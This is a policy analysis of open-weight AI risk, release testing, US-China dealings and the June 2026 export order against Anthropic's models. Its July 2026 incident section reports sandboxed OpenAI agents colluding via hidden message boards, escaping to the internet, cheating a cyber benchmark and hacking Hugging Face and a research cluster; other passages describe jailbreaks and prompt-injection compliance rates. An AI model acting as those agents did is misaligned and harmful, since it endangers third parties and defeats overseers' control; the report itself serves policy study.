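Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids the developer's filters and account checks. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, and according to AISI, users can often undo that easily by changing the model's parameters. They may not even need to, since when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

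A developer that discovers a jailbreak can fix a closed model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and the old copies keep working.

The US government has mostly not restricted open models. It debated a ban last summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's August framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues for openness on the grounds that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, calls that overstated. He argues that developers shouldn't release dangerous abilities openly, because a ransomware gang can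 change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

An American law requiring open-weight models to be tested before release would achieve little while stronger Chinese models are available. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open model, on 1 December. Anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scores higher than Ergo on a general capability index. Blocking Ergo's release would have kept very little from attackers, unless Ergo is better than Kimi at something dangerous that the index doesn't measure.

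### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a public closed model first reaching a score and a developer publishing the weights of a model that equals it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

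Estimates differ because researchers test different abilities. Epoch AI uses a general index, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses only cyber tests. CAISI (2026) combined tests in five subjects to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
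| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own set of benchmarks in advance and included questions that no developer could have trained on. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting services that make them perform worse.

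A reasonable estimate is therefore that downloadable models trail closed ones by three months in general ability on public tests and by about six months in cyberattacks. If officials permanently blocked a closed model because it was too good at hacking, they would have roughly six months before anyone could download an equally capable one. They might have somewhat longer if they tested the model as soon as it was finished, because these estimates count from a closed model's public release.

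A long review can last longer than the lag. If officials had held Fable 5.1 back for 90 days, the period in early drafts of Trump's order, and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have reached the public 26 days before Fable 5.1.

The lag could also shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is weak because a developer that learns partly by copying the leader will find it harder to overtake.

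Open-weight models can already produce some attacks, so testing future closed models would not prevent them. Researchers at Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the October report).

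### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI can't make a Chinese company submit a model, but it can download the weights and run them on its own servers. Its first large comparison, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

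The announcement of those findings also carries a political message, quoting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". A department that promotes American AI has a reason to find fault with competing models, but other researchers can download the same models and check the findings.

CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's models. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and it cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But it was still far from the frontier. On CAISI's scale, if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

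CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model had better safeguards but a familiar weakness. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused to build exploits when CAISI gave it the task without saying why. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards but not a good measure of uplift.

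Chinese developers publish few safety test results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading companies and found safety results for only 31. Only nine models had results by launch day (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). Companies may have run other tests privately, and China's compulsory filing system requires some tests, mostly of what a chatbot says.

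Speed is the main thing American officials can improve. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results back for months. The official recommends quick joint tests with allies. The British and American institutes showed in July that such tests can work when they published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The assessment gave defenders a warning, but Moonshot still released the weights, and no official in either country had the power to stop it.

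### How much do Chinese developers copy?

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It requires asking the other model a large number of questions, but not access to its weights. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes how the companies sent millions of requests, partly through proxies and resellers that hid who was asking, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The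 agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They advise American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers could harm honest customers whom a developer wrongly suspects.

Some details of the accusation are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI lists their release dates as August and September 2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, about five weeks after Fable 5, and the US government had Fable 5 taken offline for 18 of those days. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had about 19 days to collect the data, which is enough to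 improve the last stage of training but hardly explains the whole model.

In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This is plausible because American models often refuse to write exploits for the public, which leaves less for a rival to copy.

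How much time a release test gains depends on whether Chinese developers match American models on their own or by copying the models' answers. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January. Chinese developers could match it on their own by 1 August, or within three months of its release by copying its answers.

| What happens to the American model | Open equivalent appears, if copying works | If copying doesn't help |
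|---|---|---|
| Released on 1 January | 1 April | 1 August |
| Held for three months | 1 July | 1 August |
| Never released | 1 August | 1 August |

If the US official is right about distillation, a three-month hold on an American model also delays the open copy by three months, but the hold delays only the American model if distillation matters little. The administration therefore can't easily argue both that Chinese progress depends on copying and that a delay would give China the lead.

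### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

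None of this commits either country to test models or withhold their weights. The incident channel could still be useful, because neither government wants an AI system that nobody controls to break into its networks.

### The July 2026 incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models for internal use. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no internet access and no permitted way to contact each other, but they could fetch software from an internal company server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened next.

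On 12 May an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began leaving messages too, and two weeks later one found a way to reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with the server when it crashed on 4 July didn't understand its significance. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the company's cyber tests.

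One of those tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck set up a new message board by 8 July and looked for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found login details that users had accidentally exposed online for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Over the next two days agents used flaws unknown to Hugging Face to run their own commands on dozens of its servers and take some private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

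Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security alarms went off on 19 July, and its staff linked them to the break-in the next day. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most had already found their answers by cheating. They thought the test would also check how they had found them, but OpenAI's version didn't. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

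This was an accident during testing, and nobody was using the model to attack Hugging Face. The accident is direct evidence that OpenAI had failed to control its models. It also shows what such a model could do for a criminal trying to break in, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody tried the same attack without a model.

OpenAI had switched off many protections to measure what the models could do. It later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test, and that its existing monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. These findings are reassuring about OpenAI's public products but less so about testing, because testers have to remove some of the same protections to measure a model's full ability. On 29 July the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI about another accident,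 in which a test that should have been offline was connected to the internet and its fictional target shared a name with a real domain.

OpenAI then locked away the model's weights and paused some training of models meant for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts thought the models had crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development.

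### Why newer bills cover internal use

A test tied to release would have come too late, because the first note dates from a training run, before there was a finished model to test. Even a legally required test before internal use might have missed it, so companies also have to monitor models during training. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for any training or testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

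A release test can also make the problem worse by giving companies a reason not to release their strongest models. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

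The employees are unnamed, and Axios found disagreement among staff about whether the problem is fixable. But the July incident makes the report easier to believe. If companies keep their best models for internal use, a test before release would cover a shrinking share of the danger, and staff would be using untested models to write code and help build the next ones. To address this, the draft SAFE AI Act would require government tests before internal use, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers' safety plans to cover such use.

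The drawback is that officials would see far more models, many of them experiments that a company abandons within weeks. Testing every one would overwhelm CAISI. A more practical rule might require monitoring of all powerful models but full tests only for those that a company gives to many employees or connects to important systems.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use it as freely as an open-weight model. If officials block a dangerous model's release and a foreign intelligence service then copies the weights, possibly without the officials knowing, a capable attacker has the model while customers and defenders do not.

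The file is large but not hard to move. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send them in about two and a half hours. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later.

The risk of theft grows with the length of the wait. If a model has a 5% chance of being stolen each month, the chance over six months is about 26%. But a spy agency that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft would help amateurs much less than an open release would.

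OpenAI's account doesn't report any theft of weights in July, but agents took over a research cluster and reached secret credentials. The company has since tightened access to its weights. Stronger security slows researchers down because they need the weights for their daily work. Senator Warner's bill would make developers give their weights to government testers, which would create another place where the weights could be stolen.

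### Is delay alone worth its cost?

Most of these gaps mean that a release test postpones a danger without removing it. Its value is then roughly:

**value of delay = months gained × (monthly harm avoided − monthly benefit lost) + later harm that defenders prevent by using the time**

Suppose a model that is good at hacking would bring $1 billion of benefits and cause $300 million of harm each month. Holding it back for three months would lose $2.1 billion in net benefits. If banks and software companies used the model during that time to repair flaws that would have cost them $3 billion later, the delay would save a net $900 million. People who say that delay alone is a waste are right in a case like this, because the gain depends entirely on defenders making those repairs.

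The other answer is that delaying release can be worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to improve defences, because each month of delay avoids a month of risk. If public access to a model carried a one in 5,000 chance each month of an epidemic doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $2 billion a month, twice the benefit of access. Delay would then be worthwhile until an equally dangerous open-weight model became available.

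That answer, like the case for compulsory testing, depends on the worst outcomes. For cyberattacks, where the evidence is better, officials should judge a delay mainly by how many defenders get access to the model during it, because a 30-day delay in which only the NSA has access would do little to protect a hospital.

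## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Trump's executive order gave officials no power to hold back a model, but ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to take two Anthropic models away from every customer in the world. Customers got them back less than three weeks later. This is the clearest example so far of how a US administration uses power over model releases when no statute sets the terms.

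### Eighteen days

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted organisations doing defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had also approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

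| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
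| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new safeguard |

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday evening and gave no details of the security concern. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for Americans as well.

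According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government needed to shut the model down. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of CAISI's assessment, because CAISI had largely stopped publishing its findings three days before the letter.

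### How export law reached a chatbot

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The notice takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

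The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

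A foreign employee's access to controlled technology can count as an export under the "deemed export" rule. For example, if a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents.

The rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code. An engineer who works directly with a model's weights probably receives such a release, but a customer who types in a question sees only the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January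 the House passed a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because foreign laboratories can distil a model from its answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though people can work backwards from them to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. The letter, however, restricted whole models rather than particular answers.

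Commerce's legal case was therefore strongest for applying the ban to Anthropic's foreign staff, where it was least useful. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

No court has resolved these questions, and Commerce could send another letter of the same kind. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

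### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might get hold of the models, but he didn't explain how either would use them. That fear doesn't obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Norway, although a Russian spy could pose as a Norwegian customer.

Officials gave more detail in public. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the company's handling of the report.

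Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, already known flaws, and Fable wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

If that is right, this jailbreak barely helped attackers, because they could have used a weaker model without any jailbreak. The tests don't show what else the same jailbreak might have unlocked, and Anthropic ran them itself. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* defends the government on more general grounds, arguing that if Fable's safeguards are all that keeps Mythos-level hacking from the public, a serious failure in them could justify government intervention.

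*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, finds the government's case persuasive because officials can stop an export first and judge the technical merits later. How long that argument holds depends on what officials learn in the meantime. To use invented numbers, suppose a shutdown costs $20 million a day and a serious jailbreak would do $400 million of damage a day. The shutdown is worthwhile as long as the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 5%. On the first evening, with one alarming report, officials might reasonably have put that chance at 10%. After they had seen weaker models do the same things, it might have been 1%, and each further day of shutdown would have cost five times the damage it was expected to prevent.

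Anthropic told the public on the first night that GPT-5.5 could match the results. Checking that claim should have taken only days. The public evidence can justify a short emergency stop, but it doesn't explain why Fable stayed off for more than two weeks.

### Had voluntary testing become licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, both concluded that the voluntary system had become voluntary in name only. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the letter the preclearance regime that Trump's order had disclaimed.

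The wording of Executive Order 14409 doesn't support a charge that Commerce violated it. The order's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, and Commerce acted under export law, which section 5 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, does not affect. The Congressional Research Service treats the action against Anthropic as a separate approach for Congress to consider.

The effects look much more like licensing. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for the full release. Lutnick similarly wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business'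 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

At a House hearing in July, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

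This still differs from licensing, under which a company must wait for approval before launching. Anthropic could launch on 9 June without a licence, and officials had to act to stop it. Most developers never face such action. The government has a power of recall, and the threat of using it makes its requests hard for the few leading companies to refuse. It is fair to describe this as "licensing in fact" for those companies, but the phrase exaggerates the constraint on other developers.

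A recall can also be worse for customers than a licensing requirement, because it takes away a model they already use. Businesses had begun building on Fable before it became unavailable. If the government did approve the launch beforehand, it reversed that decision after three days.

### What Congress asked

On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the order, and to know whether other models had the same ability and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They requested an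 answer by 26 June.

Kessler's July testimony is the closest thing to a public reply. He said there had been no interagency review, because is-informed letters don't need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on export licences. His explanation only partly answers the question about the 2018 act. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm it, but said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When she pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he said that kind of work belonged to CAISI. He didn't describe what CAISI had found.

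Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, tried again on 3 August with a letter giving the administration 30 days to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could present evidence or appeal (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, the central question in the June dispute. The senators said a proper system would need a statute.

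### Delay to defenders and allies

The organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states may regulate their companies, but asks for a more grounded and transparent process.

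Allies waited longer to regain access because the 26 June relief went to a set of American organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, losing access had weakened some allies' cyber defences, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users at any time. A foreign bank that has lost a model once will want a second supplier, which may be Chinese. The senators noted that shares in a blacklisted Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the shutdown, though one share price is weak evidence of such a shift.

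The repair made the models less useful to defenders as well. Anthropic says the new classifier wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often, and passes blocked requests to a weaker model. Nobody has shown that the June order caused the refusals that hampered Hugging Face's defence in July, but a company that has just lost its main product over one jailbreak has a strong reason to make its models refuse too many requests.

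### Political favour

The administration and Anthropic were already fighting. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's decision to throw the company out "forever". The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

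The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later and the quick settlement both count against the idea that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. But officials only made a request of OpenAI, while they threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. Without published criteria, nobody can tell whether this difference lay in the models or in the companies' politics, and even an honest official couldn't prove which it was.

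The Center for American Progress warns that officials choosing "trusted partners" in secret could give one political party a powerful new model before an election but not the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under the current rules the public might not find out.

### Free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, compares the June order to the export controls on encryption software that it challenged in court in the 1990s. Those cases helped establish that computer code can be speech under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech in advance.

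speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* objects to the new classifier, arguing that the government privately negotiated which questions about software Fable will answer, with no published standard and no means of review. A company may choose what its model refuses to answer, but officials are arguably restricting speech if they require those refusals before the model can go back on sale.

The government's best reply is that a program that breaks into a bank is a tool, whatever language it is written in. Judges could protect an explanation of a software flaw and still let officials restrict an agent that exploits it. Fable could both explain flaws and exploit them, and no court has said where protection ends. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship law partly because it didn't guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. A law on AI models would probably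 be more likely to survive a court challenge if it included that guarantee.

### Advantage to large firms

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. The company trained a new classifier in about two weeks and promised the government dedicated teams and a large amount of computing power for joint research. A start-up with 20 engineers that had to assign ten to the same work would have little capacity left for its product, and might run out of money before its model was available again.

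Large firms are also writing the standards. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its current proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

These questions are sensible, and officials could have used them in June. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first question. But each developer would like its own jailbreaks to look minor, which is a reason for someone other than the developers to set the final scale.

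### Would a statute have helped?

Advocates of compulsory testing say the June order shows what happens without a law. A statute could define what counts as too dangerous, require officials to produce their evidence and let the company appeal. Anthropic agreed while complying with the order, saying it supports a power to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

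Dario Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay earlier that month. He would have limited it to four risks, including cyberattacks, and required an outside assessment and protections against political favouritism. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that the June order concerned one of those risks and apparently began with a third party's report, but the order had none of the protections he proposed.

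Opponents draw the opposite lesson, that officials will use any such power hastily and against companies they dislike. R Street warns that every future administration can now use such a letter. That is a good argument against broad discretion but a poor one against legislation, because Commerce acted under an existing law that would remain in place even if every AI testing bill were defeated. Someone who fears the power should therefore want Congress to narrow it.

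If the FRONTIER Act had been law, the Commerce Secretary would have had to claim an imminent catastrophic risk. A few minor, known flaws wouldn't amount to one, though a working "cyber weapon" might. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, but the bill allows 30 days for it, so the shutdown might have lasted longer than the actual 18 days.

The bill's ban on using other laws covers only imminent catastrophic risks, so a Secretary who described the danger as something less might still be able to send an is-informed letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to say whether typing a question into a model on an American server counts as an export.
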